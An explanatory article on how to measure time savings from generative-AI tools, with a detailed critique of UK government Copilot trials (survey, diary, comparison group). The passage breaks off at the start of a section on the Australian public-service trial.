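# What short trials and self-reports can show about the productivity of AI tools

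## What a trial has to measure, and how a short one can mislead

Generative-AI assistants are programs that draft text, summarise documents or write computer code on request. An organisation deciding whether to buy one often runs a trial first, giving the tool to some of its staff for a few days or weeks and then asking them how much time they saved. Researchers have also measured time savings using stopwatches, randomised experiments and months of software records, and their results do not always match what staff report. The cases below involve government staff, programmers and office workers, but the measurement problems they show are older than AI.

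Suppose an employee uses an assistant for two weeks and then writes on a questionnaire that it saves half an hour a day. That answer is a self-report, a participant's own statement of an effect rather than a record made by a clock, a log or an observer. To arrive at it, the employee has to remember how long tasks took with the assistant, guess how long they would have taken without it, and average the difference over ten working days that probably involved quite different work. The guess is an estimate of the counterfactual, what would have happened without the assistant. Time saved is the difference between the counterfactual time and the actual time. Nobody can observe that difference directly, because a person can't do the same task for the first time both with and without the assistant.

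### Memory and guesswork

People are bad at remembering how long they spent on a device. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies...* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies that compared people's reports of their use of phones, social media and the like with logs of that use. Across 66 comparisons, the correlation between reports and logs was 0.38, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. The reports therefore account for about 14% (0.38 squared) of the variation in logged use between people.

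Averaging over a group did not make the estimates accurate. In 49 comparisons, only three reported averages fell within 5% of the logged average. Of the rest, 23 were too high and 23 too low, so analysts can't apply a standard correction. Logs have faults too (some count an app running in the background as use), and 41 of the 49 comparisons concerned phones, not work. Still, people who open an assistant for a minute at a time between other jobs are using it much as they would use a phone.

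An older study closer to office work, *Biases in Retrospective Self-Reports of Time Use* (Collopy, 1996), compared the computer use that 401 managers and professionals reported with system logs. As a group, they reported 3.9 hours a day, while the logs recorded 2.7 hours of active use and 4.0 hours of connection time. The group's estimate was therefore much too high if they took "use" to mean active use, but almost exactly right if they took it to mean being connected. Individual estimates were much less accurate, with a median error of 47% relative to the person's own connection time. Light users tended to overestimate and heavy users to underestimate, so self-reports could overstate use in a pilot where most people use the tool only occasionally.

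The wording of the question also matters. Frazis and Stewart (2014), in *Is the workweek really overestimated?*, compared American survey answers about working hours with diaries of the previous day. People's answers about their "usual" weekly hours in one survey were 3.7 hours above the diaries, while answers in another about the hours they had actually worked in a particular recent week were 0.9 hours below. Time spent on housework seems even harder to estimate. *Measuring the complexity of hours at work* (2002) cites two studies in which people overestimated it by up to 50%. In a trial, asking people how much time the assistant "usually" saves them is therefore weaker than asking how much it saved them in a particular recent week.

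All of this concerns time that people actually spent. It is harder for them to judge what would have happened otherwise, because they have no memory of it. In *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021) studied three American employment and welfare programmes that researchers had tested by experiment. They compared estimates of each programme's real effect with participants' own judgements of whether it had helped them. They found essentially no relationship in two of the programmes and a modest one in the third, which they suspect is explained by a better-worded question.

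McKenzie (2018), in *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?*, asked a similar question of entrants in a business-plan competition with prizes averaging $50,000. The winners overestimated how much the prize had helped their firms survive and grow. Their guesses also didn't help identify which kinds of entrant had gained most.

A grant's effect on a firm is admittedly much harder to judge than an assistant's effect on an email. Someone who has written the same weekly report for years has a decent idea of how long it takes. Such estimates are less reliable for unfamiliar work and for tasks the person would never have started without the tool.

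### From a faster task to a whole job

Even a perfect estimate for one task does not give the saving for a job. That depends on the task mix, meaning the kinds of task a job contains and the share of working time each takes. Write *s* for a task's share of working time before the tool arrives, and *f* for the fraction of that time the tool saves. The saving for the whole job is the sum over all the tasks:

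job-level saving = (s₁ × f₁) + (s₂ × f₂) + … + (sₙ × fₙ)

If a tool halves the time spent on a task that fills 20% of the week, and the rest of the job is unchanged, the saving is 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10, or 10% of the week. In a 40-hour week, the task drops from eight hours to four. Even a tool that did the task instantly would free only 20% of the week. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) also applies it within a single task, because the minutes a worker spends instructing the assistant, waiting for it and checking its draft limit the speedup, however good the draft is. If those minutes exceed the time the task used to take, the saving is negative.

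The formula can also be used backwards to check a self-report. Suppose an employee reports saving half an hour in an eight-hour day, or about 6%. If the assistant halves the time taken by the tasks it helps with, those tasks must previously have taken an hour a day. Two short emails would not have taken that long, so an employee who used the assistant only for those has overestimated the saving.

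Averaging percentages across tasks gives a different answer from comparing total times, and often a misleading one. If the tool cuts a ten-minute email to five minutes and a five-hour report to four and three-quarter hours, the savings are 50% and 5%, which average 27.5%. But the employee has saved 20 minutes out of 310, or 6.5%. Lijo recommends comparing total times for this reason, and the difference between those totals is what a manager normally means by hours saved.

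So far we have held the mix of tasks fixed, but a useful tool will change it. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives the example of a software engineer who spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests (bundles of code changes submitted for review), each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request and does nothing for documents. The old day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, a productivity gain of 33%. But the engineer still works eight hours, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests. That work would have taken twelve hours without AI, so the gain measured on the new day's work is 50%.

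The value gain, meaning how much more useful the person's whole work has become, lies between those two figures under METR's assumptions. One assumption is that people know how much AI speeds up each task and divide their time accordingly. The evidence above gives reason to doubt this, and METR notes that the ordering could reverse where the assumption fails.

The speedup on a task can far exceed the value gained. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) describes "Cadillac tasks", which people take on only because AI has made them quick. One of its two authors started building personal apps once a coding assistant could produce a working one in a single attempt. Work that would have taken months now took minutes, which feels like an enormous gain. But he had built essentially no such apps before, which is evidence that they were not worth much to him. A questionnaire with the question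 "how long would this have taken you without AI?" about this month's tasks will count all those months as saved.

Whether the half-hour saved on a task raises productivity depends on how the employee uses it. Output is the amount of work finished, and productivity is output of a given quality per hour of work. Productivity rises if the employee finishes more work in the day, or finishes the same work and goes home earlier. It doesn't change if the employee spends the half-hour waiting for a colleague's approval.

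Time savings can also come from lower-quality work. Lijo imagines two analysts who use the same assistant to write a one-page brief that takes ninety minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads the draft, accepts it and finishes in six. The second analyst's timesheet looks much better, but somebody else will have to find the wrong figures later. Lijo therefore proposes counting the errors that get through as well as the minutes. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to fix (18 divided by 0.03). Hardly any questionnaire about time saved could measure the extra errors, because respondents don't know which errors they missed.

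### What pushes a short trial up or down

Some errors make a tool look better than it is. One is the novelty effect, a change in behaviour or opinion that occurs because a tool is new. It fades with use. In the first fortnight, people try the assistant on everything and remember the time it did something impressive. A trial that ends then has no data on whether their enthusiasm lasts.

A pilot can also mislead because the people who volunteer for it tend to like new software, or to do the sort of work they expect it to help with. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. It can happen again at the end of the trial if people who stopped using the tool early don't complete the exit survey.

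A demand effect occurs when participants give the answer they think the researcher or employer wants. In a study unrelated to AI, *"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI* (2012), Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed men in Bangalore the same 21-second music video on two identical phones. The interviewer mentioned that one phone was running her new video player, and asked which looked better. Of 200 men, 56 correctly said the two looked the same. Of the rest, 103 preferred the phone with her player and 41 preferred the other, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. Among auto-rickshaw drivers who spoke to a foreign interviewer through a translator, the ratio was 5 to 1 (35 against 7).

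Dell and colleagues then made one clip visibly worse, with far fewer pixels and half the frame rate. With no hint about which player was the interviewer's, one university student in 50 preferred the bad clip. When the interviewer presented the bad clip as hers, ten in 50 did. Many participants gave detailed technical reasons for their choice, and they seem to have believed them. One student praised the better frame rate of a video that was identical to the other. So a thoughtful, specific comment on a feedback form is weaker evidence than it looks.

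How far this carries over to an office pilot is uncertain, because the interviewer claimed the product as her own in person, and in the main test there was no real difference for participants to notice. Other experiments find smaller effects. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pools 252 results from 52 studies and puts the average effect at about a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers vary), with large differences between studies. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025), telling participants the hypothesis changed what they thought the study was about but had no detectable effect on how they behaved or answered. An anonymous online form is probably fairly safe from this bias, but a named questionnaire from the team that bought the licences is closer to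 the conditions of the Bangalore experiment.

A short trial can also make a good tool look useless, because users need time to learn how to use it. In a two-week trial, people may still be finding out which requests work and spending time on ones that fail. This learning curve lowers measured results in the same weeks that the novelty effect raises them, so a flat result in week two could mean that the two effects are offsetting each other.

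Missing tasks matter too. A fortnight in March will not contain the annual report or the autumn budget round, and if the assistant is best at those, the trial has measured the wrong weeks. (Organisers who hand-pick tasks that suit the tool make the opposite mistake.)

Low use reduces the average saving per licence. If a quarter of the staff with licences use the assistant and save 30 minutes a day each, the saving per licence is 7.5 minutes a day. Both figures are correct, but the first measures the benefit to people who used the tool, and the second measures the organisation's return on each licence it paid for.

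### Comparison groups and chance

The obvious way to estimate how users would have done without the tool is to track a comparison group of people who do not have it. Without such a group, the effects of a quiet month during the pilot will look like effects of the assistant. A comparison group from another department is better than none, but the departments may differ in workload, seniority or how keen their managers are.

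A randomised controlled trial deals with this by randomly assigning people or tasks to use the tool or go without. This splits keen and reluctant staff roughly evenly between the two groups, along with people who differ in ways nobody thought to record. The difference in results between the groups is then the effect of the tool plus luck.

Randomisation gives only average effects. Lijo points out that when each task is done once, either with the tool or without it, the data cannot show how much time the tool saved on any particular task, and they put only loose bounds on the share of tasks it helped with. Randomisation also doesn't correct a bad measure. Everyone in an AI trial knows whether they have the assistant, so if the outcome is a questionnaire, the demand effect applies only to the group with the assistant and shows up as a benefit. Telemetry, which is activity that software records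 automatically, such as emails read or minutes in an application, avoids the problem of faulty memory, but measuring time saved still requires a comparison group.

The remaining source of error is luck. Analysts express the uncertainty it creates with a confidence interval, the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data, usually stated at 95%. Parry and colleagues, for example, pooled their studies and estimated that people report 1.21 times their logged use, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.54. At the low end, people underreport by 6%, and at the high end they overreport by 54%. The interval is too wide to show whether people typically underreport or overreport, although 1.21 alone would suggest that they overreport.

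Statistical power is the chance that a study would detect an effect of a stated size if it existed, and small trials have little of it. In the Bangalore data, students questioned by the local interviewer preferred her phone by 24 to 14, and rickshaw drivers did by 19 to 9. Neither result passed the usual test, which requires a gap that chance alone would produce less than one time in twenty. The combined result, 43 to 23, did pass. Someone who had interviewed only the students might have reported that there was no bias.

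In a hypothetical trial, 50 people do an office task with the assistant and 50 do it without. Their times have a standard deviation of half the average, which is not unusual for office work. If the assistant saves 10% of the time, the confidence interval will extend about 20 percentage points either side of the estimate, and the trial will have roughly a one-in-six chance of detecting the saving. Raising that chance to 80% would take nearly 400 people in each group.

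In the trial of 100 people, an estimated saving has to reach about 20% to be statistically significant, so any success the organisers announce will be at least double the true saving. More participants would fix that, but not the errors caused by novelty, eager volunteers or a badly worded question. Even a survey of ten thousand people can produce a very precise estimate that is wrong.

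## The British civil service: one tool judged by survey, diary and comparison group

In autumn 2024 the British government gave 20,000 of its staff Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams, Excel and PowerPoint. It can draw on any document or email its user has permission to open. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports a survey of participants across twelve organisations. Two of the twelve also ran their own evaluations, the Department for Business and Trade in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) and the Department for Work and Pensions in *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026).

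Three teams studied Copilot at about the same time, with some of the same participants. One used a questionnaire, one a diary, and one a comparison with colleagues who had no licence. All three relied mainly on self-reports, but they asked different questions and handled the answers differently. For some tasks, they disagree about whether Copilot saved time.

### From tick boxes to thirteen days a year

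The cross-government trial ran from 30 September to 31 December 2024. Near the end, 7,115 people filled in the survey, about 36% of those with licences. They estimated how much time Copilot saved them on an average day by choosing a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The Government Digital Service then replaced each range with its midpoint, counted everyone in the top range as saving exactly 60 minutes, and calculated an average of 26 minutes a day. About 17% had noticed no clear saving, while more than a third reported saving over half an hour.

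The average time saved can vary considerably with the number of minutes assigned to each range of answers. When the Department for Work and Pensions asked its own users a similar question, 30% said they saved more than an hour a day, 33% said 30 to 60 minutes, 27% said less than 30 minutes, and 10% did not report a saving. Under the midpoint rule, which counts the top range as 60 minutes, the average is 37 minutes. Counting each range at its lowest value reduces the average for the same answers to 28 minutes, while keeping the midpoints but counting the top range as 90 minutes raises it to 46.

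Counting the top range as 60 minutes was cautious, since everyone in it had claimed more than that. The bottom of the scale is a worse problem because it stops at "none", so people whom Copilot slowed down could not report it. Half an hour wasted on a bad slide deck was averaged in as a small gain or nothing, and the survey could not have produced a negative result however bad the tool was.

The next step was to turn minutes into days. The Government Digital Service calculated that 26 minutes a day, repeated over a full working year, comes to 13 days. It doesn't show the working, but the figure is easy to reproduce for someone on a 37-hour week with five weeks' leave and eight bank holidays:

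- working days in the year: 260 − 25 − 8 = 227
- time saved: 227 × 26 minutes = 5,902 minutes, or about 98 hours
- length of a working day: 37 ÷ 5 = 7.4 hours
- days saved: 98 ÷ 7.4 = 13.3

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that a guess made in December, about a tool people had used for three months or less, would hold on every working day of the following year. It also adds up scattered minutes into 13 free days, which a manager could plan around, when the time may actually come as four minutes after one email and six after another, which a manager can't plan around.

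Microsoft equated the savings with giving 1,130 civil servants a full year back every year. That number matches 20,000 licences multiplied by 13 days and divided by a 230-day working year. It therefore applies the respondents' average time saving to the roughly 13,000 people who didn't fill in the survey.

The non-respondents probably used Copilot less than the respondents did. Only 2% of respondents said they had not used it, but Microsoft's dashboard showed that about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If those inactive licence holders saved nothing, and everybody else saved as much as the respondents who used it, the average saving per licence falls to about 21 minutes. If none of the non-respondents saved anything, it falls to 9 minutes. The true average is presumably between these two figures, provided the respondents estimated their own savings correctly.

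Some features of the trial would have lowered the result instead. The *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* records that some licences arrived only at the end of the first month, that Christmas disrupted the last month, and that some staff may have hesitated to learn a tool they would soon lose. Microsoft cites its own research that people can take up to 11 weeks to start forming a habit of using AI. By that estimate, someone who got a licence in late October may have barely begun to form the habit by the time of the survey.

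The novelty may also have started to wear off. Overall use held steady at about 80%, but by the end of the trial use in Word had fallen by 5% from its peak, and use in Outlook by 10%. A single survey at the end can't separate the learning curve from the novelty effect, because it has no earlier answers from the same people.

Ministers conveyed none of this uncertainty when they announced the results. In a written statement to the UK Parliament (2025), the government called the methodology "robust" and the findings "eye-opening". The Government Digital Service was more careful, and advised readers to consider the self-reported savings alongside other research on how reliable such figures are.

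### A diary with room for losses

The Department for Business and Trade had 1,000 licences for the tool from October to December 2024. It gave about 70% to volunteers and the rest to a random sample of staff, balanced by grade and directorate. The random sample was a sensible way to include people who hadn't asked for the tool.

The department asked licence holders to keep a diary for one week in November and received 300 usable diaries, a response rate of 32%. Only 18% of them, or roughly 54, came from the 300 staff chosen at random. The other 246 or so came from the 700 volunteers, who were therefore about twice as likely to respond.

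The department did not weight the results because the two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction. But one group had about 54 people, so that test could easily have missed a real difference. The department also did not test whether the groups differed in time saved.

The diary was still a better instrument than the questionnaire, because staff had to remember one week's tasks instead of summing up three months. They listed each task for which they had used Copilot that week, how many hours it took, and how many hours they would have expected it to take without Copilot. The expected time without Copilot was still a guess. Some people also entered minutes in a field meant for hours, and the department removed entries that looked like this mistake.

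This evaluation is unusually useful because the department also asked whether each person used Copilot's output and whether they would have done the task that week without a Copilot licence. If either answer was no, the department discarded the claimed time saving and counted all the time spent on the task as a loss.

Suppose an employee records three tasks, and estimates that each would have taken two hours without Copilot:

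- A briefing takes one hour with Copilot, and the employee sends it. This counts as one hour saved.
- An image for a newsletter takes half an hour, but looks wrong and goes unused. The raw saving is an hour and a half. The corrected figure is a loss of half an hour.
- A summary of an old report takes half an hour. It is useful enough, but the employee would never have written it without Copilot. Again the raw saving is an hour and a half, and the corrected figure is a loss of half an hour.

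The correction reduces the total time saved from four hours to zero. The employee spent two hours on these tasks with Copilot. Without it, the briefing would also have taken two hours, and the other two tasks would have produced nothing that anybody needed that week.

The last example is an ordinary version of the "Cadillac task" from the previous section. The table below shows how much the correction changed the estimated time savings for some of the diary tasks. Figures are average hours saved per task, and a minus sign means lost time.

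| Task | Times recorded | Raw answers | Unused output counted as lost | Extra tasks also counted as lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 114 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 234 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 48 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 92 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Writing an email | 167 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 81 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
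| Generating images | 22 | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 14 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

The saving from drafting barely changes after adjusting for extra tasks and unused output, so most drafting was work that people needed to do anyway and whose results they kept. Editing shows a larger saving than drafting in the raw answers, but loses three-quarters of it once extra tasks count as losses. Copilot seems to have prompted a lot of polishing that people would not otherwise have done. With image generation, the problem was instead that people mostly didn't use the output.

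The department did not publish a daily total, but the diaries contain enough data to estimate one. Multiplying each task's corrected saving by the number of times staff recorded the task gives about 610 hours across 300 people. That is about two hours each for the week, or 24 minutes per working day. The same calculation with the uncorrected answers gives nearly an hour a day. The correction therefore removes more than half of the saving and leaves a figure close to the 26 minutes in the cross-government survey.

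The agreement between the two figures doesn't confirm them, because both depend on the same kind of guess about how long work would have taken, made by staff who were mostly volunteers and who chose to respond. The figures could agree because they are both right or because they share the same errors. The savings were also uneven, which the averages don't show. In the department's plots of the raw answers, savings cluster near zero for every type of task, and most of the outlying answers are large savings.

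The correction can also go too far. It gives extra tasks no value, although a summary that nobody would have written by hand may still be worth half an hour. The question asked about "this week", so a task that Copilot brought forward from next week counts as extra. And if someone spent ten minutes on a useless Copilot draft and then fifty minutes writing their own, they might well report that the task took an hour. The correction would count the whole hour as lost, though Copilot wasted only ten minutes. The corrected column is a better guide to time saved than the raw one, but it does not measure the value of the work.

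### Eleven people under observation

To check the diaries, the Department for Business and Trade watched eleven people, six with Copilot and five without, do short fictional tasks in February and March 2025. Some participants analysed data in Excel and presented the results in a slide, while the others summarised two reports and wrote an email about them. One researcher timed each task from a recording, and another marked the output out of five without knowing who had used Copilot.

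| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| PowerPoint slide | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |

Copilot users summarised in less than a third of the time the comparison group took, and did better work. In data analysis they took longer and made more mistakes, although the diaries showed a saving of 0.6 hours per task even after correction. On the PowerPoint task they finished almost eight minutes sooner, but produced a slide so inaccurate that somebody would have had to redo it, so measuring time alone isn't enough.

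The email result is the hardest to reconcile with the diaries. The observed saving was 13 seconds, while the diary figure was 0.2 hours, or about 12 minutes. The department describes both as very small, but non-users took less than eight minutes to write the whole email. Real emails can be longer and more delicate than a test email, so this doesn't prove that the diary entries were wrong, but it suggests that some people greatly overestimated how long their emails would have taken without the tool.

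These sessions can't settle much, because each average comes from two or three people. Only two people summarised the reports without Copilot, so one slow reader would be enough to produce the 41-minute average. The department says to treat the results with caution, but in its conclusion it also cites them as a sign that bias had only a small effect on the diaries, even though it notes in its findings that the results conflict with the diaries on data analysis and presentations. The sample is too small to support either that claim or a strong attack on the diaries.

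### A comparison group of 2,535

Unlike these two evaluations, the one by the Department for Work and Pensions had a proper comparison group. For a trial from October 2024 to March 2025, the department gave 3,549 licences to staff in central offices, but not to front-line staff such as those in Jobcentres. In February it surveyed everyone with a licence and got 1,716 responses (48%). In March it surveyed a random sample of staff without licences, matched to the users by grade and business area, and got 2,535 responses (27%).

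The department's analysts wanted to compare how long Copilot users and non-users spent on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. Both groups could report how long they spent on email each day, although only users could report how much time Copilot had saved them. The difference between users and otherwise similar non-users then gives an estimate of the time saved, so nobody has to guess how long the work would have taken without Copilot.

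Comparing users with otherwise similar non-users is hard because licences went to volunteers and to people nominated by colleagues. The analysts therefore used regression, a statistical method that compares the two groups while adjusting for other differences between them. They adjusted for directorate, grade, gender, age, type of job and health conditions, and then for interest in AI and experience with AI tools. They fixed this plan before collecting the data and set a stricter threshold for significance because they were running eleven tests. Both precautions make it harder to pick a flattering result afterwards.

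With no adjustment, users spent 10 minutes a day less than non-users. Adjusting for the job and personal characteristics gave estimates of 10 to 12 minutes. Also adjusting for interest in AI raised the estimate to 19 minutes (95% confidence interval 17 to 22), and it stayed there when the analysts added experience with AI tools. The department used 19 minutes a day as its headline figure.

The department attributes the jump to keen staff tending to spend longer on these tasks in the first place, perhaps because they like experimenting. A comparison that ignores keenness would then hide some of the saving. This is possible, but the measure of keenness is weak because users were recalling their initial interest in Copilot after months of using it. Someone who has come to love the tool may wrongly remember being eager from the start. The department acknowledges this problem.

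Initial interest in Copilot was also by far the biggest difference between the groups. Its association with having a licence was 0.48 (on a scale from 0 for none to 1 for very strong), compared with 0.11 for grade and 0.14 for age. When one badly measured characteristic nearly doubles the estimate, an unmeasured one could move it just as far, in either direction. The interval from 17 to 22 accounts only for chance, so the full uncertainty is much greater.

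The department's headline figure of 19 minutes is the average saving per task, although it reads like a saving for the whole day. The department gives separate estimates for the eight tasks, ranging from 9 minutes a day for meeting notes to 26 for searching for information. These average 19 minutes and add up to 155, or more than two and a half hours a day. The 19 minutes is therefore a different quantity from the 26 minutes in the cross-government survey.

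The total of 155 minutes is also hard to believe, because it would be over a third of a 7.4-hour day. When asked directly how much time they saved each day, only 30% of the same users said more than an hour. Either the time people reported for the eight tasks overlapped heavily, or much of the difference between the groups had nothing to do with Copilot.

Part of the trouble may be that respondents again chose from time ranges and the analysts used the lowest value in each, so that "15 to 30 minutes" became 15. This isn't necessarily a cautious way to compare groups, because it can overstate or understate the difference between them. A non-user who spends 31 minutes on email and a user who spends 29 could appear to be 15 minutes apart instead of 2, while a non-user at 29 and a user at 16 would appear identical despite a 13-minute difference.

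A comparison group cancels only the errors that both groups make equally. Subtracting one group's average from the other's removes the error if everyone overstates their email time by ten minutes, but not if everyone overstates it by half. In that case, true times of 60 and 40 minutes become 90 and 60, and a 20-minute saving turns into 30. The subtraction removes none of the demand effect, which applies only to licence holders. When the survey went out, 77% of them were "extremely interested" in having their licence extended, which also gave them a reason to answer favourably.

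### Three answers about scheduling

Scheduling meetings is a small task, but Copilot's estimated effect on it depended heavily on the method. In the Government Digital Service survey, Copilot saved users 9 minutes. In the Department for Business and Trade diaries, it added 0.6 hours (36 minutes) each time. In the Department for Work and Pensions comparison, it saved 19 minutes a day, with an interval from 16 to 23.

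The diary loss comes from only 14 recorded cases, so one or two unusually bad ones could account for a lot of it. But even before any correction, the answers in those cases showed no saving, and participants were dissatisfied in 36% of them, the highest share for any task. The survey had no option for reporting lost time, which would help to explain its positive result.

The 19-minute figure is the strangest of the three. Scheduling made up 1% of the 1,424 uses of Copilot in the diaries, and people in the Work and Pensions interviews mostly talked about meeting notes, searching and summarising. If licence holders at Work and Pensions also rarely used Copilot for scheduling, it can't have saved them an average of 19 minutes a day on it. More likely, they differed from non-users in how much scheduling their jobs involved, or in how they filled in the form. If so, the same difference is probably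 inflating the estimates for the other seven tasks. But many respondents to the cross-government survey did report small, regular savings on scheduling, so there is reason to doubt the estimates but no proof that they are inflated.

The comparison group is most useful for meeting notes. The diaries put the corrected saving at 0.7 hours per meeting, but the comparison with non-users gives 9 minutes a day, the smallest of the eight estimates. Both could be roughly right. Diary keepers estimate how long it would take to write up the meeting by hand, which is most of an hour. Non-users mostly don't write up their meetings in that much detail, so they have less time to save. Asking non-users what they do therefore gives a better counterfactual than asking users to imagine working without the tool.

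### What such surveys are good for

Surveys like these are cheap and reach people a laboratory experiment would not. The Government Digital Service heard from staff in 14 professions and found that reported time savings were fairly similar across them, while policy staff complained that Copilot handled nuance and conflicting sources poorly. A department can use that information to decide who should get a licence or what training to offer, even if the estimates of minutes saved are wrong.

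People are also the best authorities on what they like. In the cross-government survey, 82% said they would not want to go back to working without Copilot. At the Department for Business and Trade, 72% were satisfied or very satisfied, and fewer than 1% were dissatisfied. Respondents who had wanted the tool are over-represented in these numbers, and 19% of the diary keepers skipped the question. But people can report a preference without knowing how they would have performed without the tool, and that preference has some value to an employer whether or not the work gets done faster.

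The strongest reason to ask people directly is probably that an average of minutes saved would leave out almost all of the benefits for accessibility. One employee with a hearing disability, who had to concentrate on every word of every meeting, said that with Copilot taking notes they could relax enough to take a sip of water. A dyslexic colleague felt more confident writing reports. The Department for Work and Pensions heard similar accounts from staff with ADHD and with speech and language difficulties.

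The accessibility finding is believable mainly because people interviewed in separate departments described specific ways in which Copilot helped them. The statistical evidence is weaker. The Department for Business and Trade reports that neurodiverse staff were more satisfied than others, at a 90% confidence level, and more likely to recommend Copilot, at 95%. However, it ran 14 tests on health conditions and disabilities and got three positive results, when chance alone would produce one or two at a 90% threshold.

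Usage logs are another easily collected source of evidence, and they can be used to check the self-reports. At Business and Trade, the dashboard recorded an average of 72 Copilot actions per licence holder over 63 working days, or 1.14 a day. About 64% of licence holders used the tool in a given week and 30% on a given working day. At that rate, each action would have to save about 23 minutes to produce the self-reported saving of 26 minutes a day. That is possible for a good summary of a long report, but not for fixing the tone of an email. Survey respondents were probably heavier users, so the figures don't strictly contradict each other, but the logs make 26 minutes hard to accept as an average for all licence holders.

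### Whether anybody got more done

In its summary, the Department for Business and Trade wrote that its evaluation "did not find evidence that time savings have led to improved productivity". This is the department's most widely repeated finding. Civil Service World's *Copilot*, a news story about the evaluation, had a headline announcing time savings "but no productivity improvement", which is a much stronger claim than the department made.

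Later in the evaluation, the team writes that it "did not find robust evidence" of improved productivity, and explains that it had collected little data on this because it was not a key aim. "Productivity" was one of the evaluation's three themes, but the questions under that heading were about time savings and extra workload. Nobody counted briefings, cases or decisions before and after Copilot arrived.

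The department did hear from six colleagues without Copilot licences, five in a focus group and one by email, who had not noticed any improvement in the people around them. But a saving of 26 minutes is about 6% of a working day, and hardly anyone would notice a colleague becoming 6% more productive, particularly if the colleague used the time to check work more carefully. These six would very likely have given the same answer whether or not Copilot had raised productivity.

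Evidence of no gain would come from a precise estimate of the effect on output. Suppose a department counted finished casework for users and non-users, and estimated that Copilot changed output per hour by 1%, with a confidence interval from −1% to 3%. That would be good evidence against a 6% improvement. An interval from −15% to 17% would provide no evidence for or against a gain. The Business and Trade evaluation is even less informative, because it has no measure of output from which to calculate an interval.

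The other two evaluations don't fill the gap. The *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* acknowledges that it was not possible to identify how people spent the time they saved. In the Department for Work and Pensions survey, 89% of respondents said they had used the saved time for other work tasks, and about 60% said they had used it to improve the quality of their work or to plan ahead. These answers are encouraging, but most people would tell their employer the same thing. Business and Trade interviewees were perhaps more candid. Some said they spent the time on strategic work, others on training or a lunchtime walk. A walk may well benefit the person and their afternoon's work, but it isn't itself output. Settling the question would require records of completed work, like those researchers have since collected in studies of office workers.

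### The coding trial and later evaluations

A similar survey of government programmers produced a figure more than twice as large. The Government Digital Service's *AI coding assistant trial* (2025) covers November 2024 to February 2025, when staff in more than 50 public bodies tried GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini Code Assist, which suggest code as a programmer types and answer questions about it. The report gives an average saving of 56 minutes a day, or about 28 working days a year, based on 424 survey responses.

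The extrapolation uses the same method as before, and the scale again ran from 0 to 120 minutes, with no option for lost time. The Government Digital Service warns that savings on different tasks might overlap and that respondents may have been too optimistic. It made 2,500 licences available, but programmers activated only 1,273, and about a third of those who activated one responded to the survey.

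The software's own records show that GitHub Copilot users accepted 15.8% of the lines of code it suggested. Only 39% of survey respondents said they had committed suggested code, meaning saved it into a project. The reported saving of 56 minutes could still be right, because bad suggestions can be ignored quickly and an assistant can save time by explaining an error message without adding any code to the finished program. But respondents attributed 24 of the 56 minutes to creating code or analysis, which is a lot for a group in which most people did not report committing any of the tool's code.

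All of these results are for the tools of late 2024 and early 2025. Microsoft added features to Copilot during the trial, including agents that could draw on an organisation's own data, but the evaluators left those out. AI models have improved a great deal since, so the poor results in Excel and PowerPoint are probably out of date, though the weaknesses of the questionnaires remain.

Evaluations also take a long time to appear. The Work and Pensions results came out in January 2026, ten months after the trial ended. In September 2026, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), an evaluation of an assistant that its predecessor department had built in-house. That trial had finished eighteen months earlier, in March 2025.

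In June 2026, the English health service began giving Copilot to half a million people after a trial with 30,000 participants reported savings of 43 minutes per person per day (Constantin, 2026, *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*). At that scale, each minute saved per person per day equals the working time of about 1,100 full-time staff. If the true saving were 20 minutes, the trial figure would overstate the benefit by the equivalent of about 25,000 full-time staff.

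## The Australian public service: judging a tool that few used often

The Australian government announced a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot in November 2023, about two weeks after the product went on general sale. Most participants used it a few times a week or less, which makes the results hard to interpret. They may have used it so little because it didn't help them, or they may not have used it enough to know how much it would help.

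The main trial ran from January to June 2024. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2024) reports 5,765 licences in 56 agencies, but its *Appendix A* reports 7,769 in almost 60. The Australian Treasury joined late, after finishing the annual budget, and gave Copilot to 218 staff for 14 weeks, from 20 May to 23 August. It published its results in *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025).

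Both evaluations relied mainly on repeated surveys. The response rates below for the wider trial are ranges because they depend on which licence count is right.

| Survey | Wider trial | Treasury |
|---|---|---|
| First | 29 February–11 April: 1,556 replies (20–27%) | 20–31 May: 153 replies (66%) |
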